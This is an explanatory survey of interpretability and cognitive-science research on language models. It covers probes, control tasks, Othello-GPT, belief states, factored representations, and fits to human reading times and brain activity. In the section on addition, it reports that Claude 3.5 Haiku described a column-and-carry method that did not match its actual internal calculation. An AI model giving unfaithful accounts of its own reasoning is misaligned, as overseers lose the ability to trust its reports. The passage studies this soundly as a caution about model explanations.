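Models that make similar predictions can also differ internally. Chen and colleagues looked at 25 BERT models that other researchers had trained from different seeds. The models varied in how closely their attention followed grammar, but this variation had no clear relation to their loss or their scores on the grammar test.

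## What probes find inside trained models

Researchers can't tell from a model's loss how it represents text, so they train probes, which are small classifiers or regressions that predict a chosen quantity from the model's internal activity.

### Training a probe

To build a probe for parts of speech, a researcher runs a language model on sentences that people have labelled and records the vector of internal activity for each word. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the labels from the vectors, without changing the language model, and tests it on new sentences. The simplest kind, a linear probe, scores each label by multiplying the numbers in the vector by fixed weights and adding the results. A non-linear probe is a small neural network and can find more complicated patterns.

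A high score may mean that the model represents parts of speech, or only that the probe has learned the task. The vector for "dog" usually reveals which word it is, so a flexible probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much probes can memorise by randomly giving each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, which the word kept wherever it appeared. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe has to memorise them. The table shows accuracy for probes on ELMo, an older language model.

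| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on meaningless ones. The small network's score is little evidence of what ELMo represents, because the network did almost as well on the meaningless labels. Comparing probes by selectivity can also change which part of a model seems to represent something best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

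Random labels are also an imperfect test. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that gets the labels by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective method, although other tests suggested the opposite. The control is valid only if a model's representations can't help with random labels, and that may be false.

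Researchers may also need a control that fits their question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would help it when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.28 and 0.26 respectively, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

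Sometimes the input itself gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared several well-known probes with classifiers and regressions that saw only surface features of the text, such as short runs of letters:

- **Geography.** The spelling of place names explained 61% of the variation in their coordinates worldwide. Probes on Llama-2 recovered between 63% and 77% of what spelling left unexplained. For places in New York City, the probes did no better than spelling.
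- **Truth.** A text classifier trained on true and false comparisons of numbers was at chance (49%) on statements about Spanish translations. Probes trained on the same comparisons reached 97%.
- **Users' age, gender, education and status.** The text classifier scored between 92% and 98%, and the probes scored between 94% and 98%.

The results for geography and truth suggest that the models represent more than the wording. The result for user attributes doesn't show whether they do, because the conversations were written to reveal those attributes.

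Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the model's internal activity contains the information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change that activity until the probe gives a different reading, then see whether the model's output changes to match.

### A board game the network never saw

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues used this test on a network trained to predict moves in Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

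Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It received only each game's moves as square names, such as "C4", and had to predict the next one. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because another version trained without any games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

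A non-linear probe identified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered the network's activity until the probe's output changed for a single disc, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 when the activity was left unaltered. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could reach, so the network's predictions did not rely only on memorised positions.

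Linear probes did much worse, with error rates above 20%, which suggested that the network had no simple representation of the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found one in the same network by labelling each disc as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours") instead of black or white. This raised the accuracy of a linear probe from about 75% to 99.6%.

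The Othello network labels each disc "mine" or "yours" according to whose turn it is, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. The same direction in the network's activity therefore stands for black on one turn and white on the next, which is why a linear probe for colour fails. These labels would be inconvenient for a spectator, but they suit the task. A legal move traps "your" discs between "mine", whichever colour is playing, so the network needs one set of rules instead of two. Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's predictions by adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to its activity.

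Garg's comparison supports labelling discs "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. A classifier given who had placed each disc, but not which discs had later changed colour, was 80% accurate for black and white, better than the linear probe. For "mine" and "yours", a similar classifier scored 81% and the probe 99%, so the network must represent the effects of captures as well as the moves themselves.

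The network thus represents a human concept, the state of the board, in coordinates people would be unlikely to choose, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. The result doesn't depend much on the particular network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

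### Many local rules

A person follows a game of Othello by updating the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't work this way, because it would need a layer for each move, and it has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves.

OthelloGPT seems to rely instead on many rules that each cover a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that earlier researchers had found. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". It doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The rule is sometimes wrong, but later layers usually correct the error.

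Singh and colleagues measured how well such rules explain the network. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In one layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing neurons like these with their trees made the network's predictions only slightly less accurate.

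They also switched off the neurons that detected a particular pattern and measured the effect on moves that were legal only because of that pattern. Outside the squares nearest the centre, the move's probability dropped below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% for moves that relied on a different pattern. The neurons matter, but other parts of the network must support the same predictions. Singh and colleagues also cite evidence of circuits that track changes of ownership across many moves, so the network doesn't rely only on local rules.

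Not every prediction relies on the network's representation of the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the network often computed the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Most empty squares are legal moves at that stage of the game, so a cruder method may be enough.

The rules of Othello fit in a paragraph, while a list of hundreds of local rules is far longer, so the limit on computation seems to matter more here than description length. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a "world model" as an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. Othello-GPT has a world model in this sense, although it doesn't update it as a person would.

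### Tracking several possibilities at once

In Othello, the moves determine the board exactly. A piece of text usually leaves several possibilities open, and the best predictor has to keep a probability for each. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) calls this set of probabilities a belief state. It illustrates the idea with a machine that writes a 0, then a 1, then the result of a fair coin flip (0 or 1), and repeats. The machine has three hidden states, one for each step of the cycle. An observer who starts reading at a random point has to work out which state the machine is in.

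After each digit, the observer multiplies the probability of each state by the chance that it would have produced that digit, rescales the results to add up to one, and moves each state's probability to the state that follows. Suppose the first digit is 1, which rules out the fixed 0. The fixed 1 always produces this digit and the coin flip produces it half the time, so the fixed 1 is twice as likely to be the source. The observer should therefore expect a coin flip next with probability 2/3 and a fixed 0 with probability 1/3.

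| Digits so far | Fixed 0 next | Fixed 1 next | Coin flip next | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next digit but differ in what follows. If the next digit is 0, the one after it must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. An observer who remembered only the next-digit probabilities would lose information needed one step later.

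This machine has three states, but an observer can pass through seven different belief states. For some other three-state machines, the number is infinite. The best predictor may therefore need a much more detailed representation than the simplest account of how the data arose.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two such processes. In the first, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. A linear map from the network's 64-number activity vector to the three probabilities reproduced the fractal closely. The map became more accurate as the loss fell, and the fractal disappeared when the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

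The second process produced two random bits, followed by a third that was 1 if the first two differed and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched distances between the next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The layers together contained the whole belief state, though no single layer did.

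A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so the theory doesn't strictly require it to store everything at each position. It can still save work by preparing information that later predictions will use. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested a version of Othello-GPT with "myopic" training, in which the loss on later moves can't shape the activity at earlier ones. This network represented the board much worse, but its training was unstable and its predictions were worse too, so it is hard to isolate the cause of the weaker board representation.

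Probes may also be able to read belief states from networks that never learned them. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), linear probes explained between 78% and 93% of the variation in belief states for transformers whose loss was within about 0.02 nats of the minimum. But they did about as well on untrained transformers, and a predictor that used only the last four tokens matched or beat the probes. A random network preserves much of its recent input, which may be nearly all a probe needs. Shai and colleagues found stronger evidence of learning, since the representation improved during training, but they didn't alter the networks' activity to test whether the networks used the representation.

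### Belief states in language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) carried out that test on six open models with up to nine billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters from one of 40 artificial processes, 30 of which the researchers designed for the study. The models had to work out the process from the prompt alone, and their predictions stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 letters.

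Linear probes explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in belief states. For two of the four families of process, the model's activity contained more information about the belief state than the next-token probabilities could provide. When the researchers inserted a different belief state at the last ten positions, the model's predictions moved towards the ones that state implied. Inserting a random belief state had no such effect.

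This is good evidence that the models use something close to a belief state, though changing a belief state also changes the next-token probabilities, which may account for some of the effect. The models' final predictions were typically only as good as those of a predictor that knows the process and uses just the last three to five letters. For most combinations of model and process, the model's internal activity contained enough information to predict better than it did. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well, so the results don't show how often language models track belief states in ordinary text.

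*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) comes closer to ordinary text. It used a hidden variable with eight states to steer one model's writing, then trained a second model on the output. Probes on the second model recovered a noisier version of the ideal observer's belief state. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for belief states in a pretrained language model without planting a hidden variable. Only one group of features passed tests of both prediction and intervention.

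A linear probe may also miss part of the structure. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2 samples from a normal distribution and found that the model's estimates of the mean and spread lay on a curved surface in its activations. Moving the activations in a straight line took them off this surface and changed things the researchers had meant to leave alone.

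### Dividing the world into parts

Most of these experiments look at what a network represents once it predicts well. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether networks would learn a compact representation or one that predicts better. Each token combined the outputs of five separate processes, as a single number might record the results of five dice. The networks received only the combined token, one of 432 possible tokens, with no indication that it had five parts.

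Each of the five processes has three hidden states, so there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A joint representation keeps a probability for every combination, which takes 242 numbers because the probabilities must sum to 1. A factored representation keeps separate probabilities for each process, which takes only 2 × 5 = 10. If the processes are independent, both representations allow the same loss. The networks learned a representation very close to the factored one, with 11 dimensions accounting for 95% of the variation in their activity. Larger networks with plenty of room for the joint representation did much the same.

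The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. A token that fits what one process was likely to do is probably genuine, so it is also stronger evidence about the other four processes. A factored representation can't record this connection, so it predicts somewhat worse.

The networks still moved to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps, however many tokens were random. The networks stayed there until training ended if few tokens were random, but if many were, they gradually used more dimensions and learned the predictions they had been missing. This fits the idea that networks learn a simple representation first and move away from it only if doing so improves prediction enough. But the 95% measure could miss a small amount of information about the connections, so the networks that seemed to keep the factored representation may have departed from it slightly.

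"Simple" here means having few dimensions, and people would not necessarily recognise the parts. In a large model, lack of space would strengthen the preference for simple representations. Representing twenty processes of this kind would take about 3.5 billion numbers jointly but 40 separately, so a model of a world with many parts almost has to treat most of them as independent.

### How language models add

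People usually add numbers in columns, carrying a one when a column comes to more than nine. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found a different method in three language models, similar to the Clock in small networks trained on modular addition. The language models represent each number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

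To add 36 and 59 on the circle that repeats every ten, a model rotates six tenths of a turn for 36 and nine tenths for 59. The total is one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of the answer. On the circle that repeats every hundred, the two rotations add up to 95 hundredths of a turn. In one of the models, layers 14 to 18 built the helix for the sum and layers 19 to 27 converted it into an answer.

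The circles for 10 and 100 match the decimal system people use to write numbers, so human notation may shape a model's representation even when the model's procedure isn't human.

A model can describe a more human-like method than the one it used. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and adding the tens. Next-token training rewards explanations like those people write, whether or not they match the model's own calculation. It would therefore be a mistake to infer a model's internal concepts from its explanations.

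### Good predictions without the expected concepts

A probe shows what a researcher can read from a network, but not what the network would do with it on a new task. Vafa and colleagues' experiment with planetary forces tests how a network extends a small amount of data from a new task, which is why they call it an inductive bias probe. A network that represents the planets' motion in Newton's terms should need only a few examples of forces to make sensible predictions about other cases.

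The orbit predictor failed this test because it produced a nonsensical law of gravity, even though Newton's law is short and familiar to people. Networks that did better on the test also did better when retrained for other tasks that depend on the same world model, so the test seems to measure something useful. A poor result might still come partly from the retraining, if gradient descent finds a shortcut on the new data before it uses a better representation.

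*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* argues that poor internal organisation may be common even when a network's output is excellent. It compares networks that draw the same picture. Some came from a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Others learned by gradient descent to copy the finished pictures. In the bred network that draws a skull, changing one weight could open or close the mouth. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the skull in ways that didn't correspond to its parts.

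The paper calls the trained networks' representations fractured, because they split what should be a single concept into disconnected pieces, and entangled, because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. It hypothesises that ordinary training tends to produce such representations. The networks in the comparison are tiny and each draws a single picture, so representing a mouth separately from the rest of a skull does little to improve their output. A language model is trained on text that combines the same concepts in many ways, so separating them may help it more.

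Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues describe their factored representations as a reason for optimism. Their networks separated independent parts without any special design, though the artificial data had clear parts to find. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) agrees that the problem is real and adds that representations with the same outputs can respond differently when someone changes part of them. Researchers could therefore look for fractured concepts in a language model by changing a concept in one context and checking whether the model's predictions also change in other contexts where it applies.

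## Language models compared with human reading and brain activity

Researchers use probes to look for quantities they have chosen in advance, such as the owner of a disc on an Othello board. Psychologists and neuroscientists compare models with people more directly. They measure how long people spend on each word of a text, or how their brains respond to it, and test how well a language model predicts the measurements. They consider a model human-like if it gives low probability to the words that slow readers down, or if its internal activity can be used to predict the readers' brain activity.

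### From probability to reading time

Most of the reading studies are based on surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s. According to the theory, the difficulty of reading a word is proportional to its surprisal, which is minus the log of its probability given the words before it. Next-token training minimises this quantity on average. For a word of several tokens, researchers add up the surprisals of the tokens.

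Suppose a model gives "spoon" a probability of 1/2 and "pencil" a probability of 1/1,024 after "she stirred her tea with a". The surprisal is 1 bit for "spoon" and 10 bits for "pencil". Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, cite an estimate that reading slows by about two milliseconds for each extra bit of surprisal from GPT-2. People should therefore take about 18 milliseconds longer to read "pencil" than "spoon".

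Researchers record reading times in two main ways. In self-paced reading, people press a key to reveal each new word. In eye tracking, a camera follows their gaze, and a common measure is first-pass time, which is how long the eyes stay on a word before first leaving it. Long words take longer to read in any context, so researchers score a language model by what its surprisal adds to simpler information:

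1. They fit a regression that predicts reading times from baseline features, such as each word's length and its position in the sentence.
2. They fit a second regression that also includes the model's surprisal.
3. They subtract the first regression's log-likelihood from the second's.

The log-likelihood is the log of the probability that a regression assigns to the observed reading times. A gain of 0.018 nats per word means that surprisal explains about 3.5% of the variation that the baseline features left unexplained. Gains of this size are typical, so even a good fit leaves most of the variation in reading times unexplained.

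Like the loss, this score depends only on the model's probabilities, not on the representations behind them.

### Better predictors, worse fit

According to Oh and Linzen (2026), early studies consistently found that models that predicted the next word better also fitted human reading times better. If this pattern had held, lower loss would have meant more human-like expectations. But researchers found exceptions in Japanese in 2021, and Oh and Schuler then reported one in English in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022).

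In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times*, Oh and Schuler (2023) tested checkpoints of eight Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, to find where the relationship reverses. They used self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories, and eye-tracking data from ten people who read newspaper editorials. For most of the models, the fit to both datasets was best after 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. It then got worse over the remaining 99% of training, while the models' predictions of the text kept improving. Model size made no consistent difference to the fit at its peak, but by the end of training, the larger the model, the worse the fit.

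Oh and Schuler also trained eight smaller models. At the end of training, the one with two layers and 192-number vectors fit reading times best. Smaller models predicted both the text and the reading times less well, while larger ones predicted the text better but the reading times worse. On a plot of fit against perplexity, models of different sizes lay along a single curve. So the fit seems to depend on how well a model predicts text, whether the improvement comes from more parameters or more training.

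This is the clearest evidence so far that better prediction can make a language model less human-like in at least one respect. But the loss falls a long way between step 1,000 and the end of training, so the evidence concerns much better predictors rather than slightly better ones. The rise and fall also resembles part of Olah's curve, but the peak comes far too early to match it, because a Pythia model at step 1,000 is still far worse than humans at understanding text.

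### Rare words and attention heads

Part of the explanation is that large models predict rare words better than human readers do. After "the capital of Burkina Faso is", a large model may give "Ouagadougou" a probability close to 1, while many readers will slow down at the word. Oh and Schuler found that large models' surprisal underestimates reading times most severely for nouns and adjectives, which they expect to be the words that models learn to predict from huge amounts of text. If this is right, a model may have the same concept of a capital city as a reader and differ only in being able to name more capitals.

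In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) suspected that the fit to human reading peaks because two kinds of specialised attention head appear at that point in training. One kind follows grammatical links between words, like the heads that Chen and colleagues studied in BERT. The other kind, called induction heads, copies earlier patterns. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared in a passage and "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely.

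They tested Pythia models and small GPT-2 models that they trained themselves with different batch sizes, which changed when the heads appeared. The heads appeared after about 64 million tokens in some of the small models, compared with two billion in Pythia. In three of four collections of reading times, the models fit best at about the point when the heads appeared. The exception was MECO, which has some known errors. The two-billion-token figure therefore seems to result from how developers trained Pythia rather than from a general limit.

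To test whether the heads lower the fit directly, Aoyama and Wilcox switched them off one at a time. In one Pythia model, the more a head copied, the more removing it improved the fit to the newspaper data (r = 0.7). But in the small GPT-2 models this relationship was generally reversed. None of the 200 such correlations they calculated across models, checkpoints and datasets remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

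They then trained two-layer models with a penalty on one kind of specialised attention. The penalty on grammatical attention generally improved the fit at the end of training. On the stories, the ordinary model's fit declined after the heads appeared, while the penalised models' fit levelled off or kept rising. The penalty on copying had mixed effects and worsened the fit on MECO. The fit still declined somewhat for many models and datasets, perhaps because the penalties did not fully prevent attention from specialising.

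The penalised models also did worse on a grammar test. If they predicted text worse too, as Chen and colleagues' penalised BERT models did, the better fit may have come from weaker prediction in general. Attention that follows grammatical links resembles a linguist's analysis of a sentence, but suppressing it brought the models' surprisal closer to readers' behaviour, so these two senses of "human-like" can conflict.

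### Readers' eyes and short runs of words

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose a simpler explanation. Reading times may mostly reflect short-range statistics, such as bigram and trigram frequencies, in which case a model would fit them only while its predictions resemble those statistics. Pythia's predictions are most similar to bigram and trigram statistics at around training step 1,000, which is also when they fit reading times best.

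Michaelov and Levy argue from timing that the eyes often have to move on before the reader has fully worked out what the sentence means. The eyes usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the brain needs more than 100 of those to prepare the next movement. They estimate that the decision to leave a word begins at most about 450 milliseconds after the eyes landed on the previous one. At that point the brain is still producing the N400 for the previous word, an electrical response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and that many researchers link to retrieving its meaning.

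Michaelov and Levy calculated n-gram surprisal from six large collections of text and compared it with reading times in the Provo corpus, an eye-tracking dataset from 470 people who read 55 short passages. Single-word and bigram surprisal matched reading times best, and each longer n-gram matched them less well. Using more text to estimate the bigrams did not weaken the match.

They then followed the Pythia models through training. The more closely a checkpoint's surprisal matched bigram surprisal, the more closely it matched first-pass reading times, with a correlation of 0.993 across checkpoints. Total reading time followed trigram surprisal most closely. The pattern held for two other model families and for a second dataset, in which people read a whole novel.

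The 0.993 correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two quantities that rise and then fall at the same points in training will be highly correlated. Michaelov and Levy also used plain correlations with reading time and did not control for word length, which may account for some of the match because common words tend to be short. Still, their explanation fits the finding that models with limited access to earlier words often predict reading times better.

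If Michaelov and Levy are right, the reversal shows little about whether better predictors lose human concepts. A reader's eye movements may depend on something close to bigram counts even while the reader is thinking about the plot. Michaelov and Levy do not claim that people understand language through n-grams, and they cite evidence that more powerful models predict the N400 better, even though those models predict reading times worse.

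### The predictions of the inner layers

Nearly all of these studies used the probabilities from a model's last layer. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) also calculated surprisal from earlier layers. They applied the model's readout directly to an earlier layer's vector, skipping the remaining layers. A second version of the method first applies a linear correction, because earlier layers may encode information in a slightly different form.

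The study tested 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters. The table shows the average gain in log-likelihood for some of its data, in thousandths of a nat. In the Maze task, people must choose which of two words continues a sentence, so they can't move on until they have processed the context.

| Measure | First fifth of layers | Last fifth of layers |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass time, newspaper editorials | 16.5 | 10.4 |
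| Self-paced reading, stories | 23.6 | 7.1 |
| Maze task, stories | 1.6 | 31.8 |
| N400, from a 2007 experiment | 0.9 | 27.7 |

Fast responses generally matched early layers, and slower ones matched later layers. There were exceptions, such as one set of sentences with complex grammar, where even first-pass reading times matched the later layers best.

When Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's best layer, larger models fitted the human data as well as smaller ones or better. The main exception was the Maze task on the stories, where larger models still did worse. Choosing the best layer favours large models somewhat, since a model with 64 layers has more chances of a good fit than one with six. But for the reading data where the reversal was strongest, typically about 80% of a large model's inner layers beat the best last-layer score in its family, so the good fits were not limited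 to a few lucky layers.

These results partly support Michaelov and Levy, because the surprisal of early layers was also closest to bigram surprisal. They also suggest that a large model keeps the simple prediction when it learns a better one, perhaps by computing something like it in early layers and refining it in later ones. However, a similar prediction does not prove that the representation behind it has survived from early training. In an experiment with multilingual models and 13 languages, the best-fitting layer was again usually an inner one, but larger models still fit worse in several languages.

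### Three sets of Chinese readers

Most of the evidence for the reversal comes from English. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five models on 30 billion tokens of Chinese text and compared them with three eye-tracking datasets. The table shows how much surprisal from three of the models, late in training, improved predictions of total reading time. The figures are totals over each dataset, so they can be compared only within a row.

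| Dataset | Text | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN | detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| HKP | news reports | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| MECO | encyclopaedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 |

For the novel, larger models fitted better and longer training barely worsened the fit. For the news reports and the encyclopaedia-style passages, the largest model's fit peaked early in training and then fell, as in English.

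The n-gram explanation accounts for only part of this. Late in training, the largest model's surprisal had moved equally far from trigram statistics on the novel and on the news reports. Yet its fit fell from its peak by no more than 3% on the novel, compared with 24% to 41% on the news, depending on the measure. Zhu and colleagues suggest that genre may matter, but only one of their datasets is a story. Genre is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Michaelov and Levy's account held for English readers of the same novel. The Chinese n-gram counts came from Wikipedia, which may not reflect the language of a detective story well.

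Language models that predict text better are worse models of human readers on many datasets, but not all. Whether this holds for a new dataset seems to depend on the text and the readers.

### When a sentence misleads its reader

Some of the difficulty people have when reading does not seem to come from prediction. In "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", most people first think the girl is feeding the lamb. At "remained" they have to reinterpret the sentence, because it means that someone fed the lamb to the girl. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence. Adding "who was" after "girl" removes the ambiguity, so researchers can compare reading times with and without those words.

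In the experiment that Timkey, Dillon and Linzen describe, ambiguity added more than 300 milliseconds to the time people took to read the critical words of sentences like this. It also raised GPT-2's surprisal by about four bits, which at two milliseconds per bit predicts a delay of only eight milliseconds. The prediction is in the right direction but underestimates the effect nearly fortyfold.

One possible reason is that a language model can keep more interpretations open than a person can. Timkey and colleagues tested this with networks that explicitly build grammatical trees, limiting them to between one and 1,000 interpretations. Allowing fewer interpretations increased the predicted delays, but they remained far shorter than human delays, even when the researchers removed the correct interpretation and forced the network to continue with the wrong one. They conclude that explaining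 the full human delay requires a further process, such as rebuilding the sentence's structure after a mistake.

Timkey et al. (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the eye movements of hundreds of people. Next-word probabilities explained the early stages of reading, but not the difficulty of fitting a word into its context, which shows up when readers look back and reread. So a model's probabilities could exactly match a person's expectations and still fail to predict how long that person takes to read.

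### Two ways to predict brain activity

Brain studies use either the model's surprisal or its internal activity. Most use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small volumes of the brain, typically every two seconds. They focus on the language network, a group of regions mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words.

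Brain activity results resemble those for reading when surprisal is the predictor. In *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, Lin and Schuler (2025) compared 17 models on data from 78 people listening to stories and a smaller group reading short passages. Surprisal from larger models predicted brain activity significantly worse in both datasets. When they averaged the data across people, the result remained significant for the stories but not for the passages.

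The internal activity of larger and better models has usually matched brain activity more closely. In these studies, a regression predicts the response in each part of the language network from a model's vector for a word or sentence, which contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that better next-word predictors also predict brain responses better, and that the best models account for nearly all the explainable (non-noise) variation. Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, found that similarity to fMRI activity increased with model size and training data across 23 models.

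Both sets of results can be true. Surprisal is a single number that depends on the probability given to the word that appeared. A model that gives "Ouagadougou" a probability near 1 has much lower surprisal at that word than most readers do, but its vector may still record that the word is a noun, a place and a capital city. Better prediction could therefore make surprisal less human-like while making the vector more informative about the other things the brain responds to.

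### How much of the brain score comes from the method

Larger models also have longer vectors, which give the regression more inputs. Kuribayashi and colleagues mention this as a possible distortion in the fMRI work. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) removed the advantage by selecting the same number of units from every model, usually 128. These were the units that responded most selectively to language, chosen in the way neuroscientists locate the language network in a person. Model size was then no longer a reliable guide to how well a model predicted brain activity.

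Scores also depend on how researchers divide their data. If sentences from one passage appear in both the training and test data, the regression can score well by detecting the topic. When AlKhamissi and colleagues held out whole topics, the scores of trained models fell by about half. Untrained models, with random parameters, still scored about half as well as trained ones under this stricter test. Much of the untrained models' score seems to come from combining information across words, since networks that received only the last word did worse.

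AlKhamissi and colleagues also checked whether each scoring method gave lower scores when the model received random tokens instead of the sentences people had read, and found that one popular method did not. Representational similarity analysis, which Ren and colleagues used, separated real from random input less clearly than regression did, and AlKhamissi and colleagues consider it unsuitable for these datasets. This weakens the evidence that similarity to the brain grows with model size.

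With the stricter method, AlKhamissi and colleagues followed eight Pythia models through 34 training checkpoints and compared them with five sets of brain recordings. The match with brain activity peaked between two and eight billion tokens, then levelled off or declined. It rose with scores on grammar tests, which levelled off at around four billion tokens. Scores on tests of world knowledge and reasoning kept rising long afterwards and were more weakly related to the brain match. The researchers conclude that models develop abilities beyond those of the brain's language network, which mainly represents the form of language.

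A model that outgrows the language network may still resemble human thought. People with damage confined to the brain's language areas can lose language and still do arithmetic or reason about what others believe, so these abilities depend on other parts of the brain. What a model learns after eight billion tokens might resemble activity in those other parts, or it might resemble nothing in the brain. We can't tell which from scores for the language network alone.

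Not all the results show a plateau. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models*, found that four Pythia models, with up to a billion parameters, predicted the language network better as training went on. The study used whole layers, rather than a fixed number of selected units, to predict responses to 1,000 sentences averaged across five people. The difference in method may explain the disagreement, but nobody has yet tested this directly.

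### Shared features or shared processes

A language model may get a good brain score even if the brain does not learn or process language by predicting the next word. Antonello and Huth, whose argument several of these papers cite, point out that a network trained to predict words will learn many generally useful features of language, and that these features may help to predict brain activity.

*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) shows that a model's brain-alignment score depends strongly on its training text. The study used brain recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. LLaMA-2-7B, which Meta trained mostly on English, reached 85% of the highest possible score for English listeners and 50% for Chinese ones. Baichuan2-7B, a model of the same size and design trained largely on Chinese, reached 59%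 for English listeners and 85% for Chinese ones. This reversal is hard to attribute to differences between laboratories, although each language was recorded at a different one. The score therefore reflects the training text at least as much as any general tendency of networks to process language as people do.

Brain scores based on a model's internal activity can differ between models that predict equally well, unlike reading-time scores. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) created such models by fine-tuning BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model to keep predicting text while removing information that would help to predict people's brain activity. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies in the same way but shuffled the order of the brain scans, so that the scans no longer matched the text.

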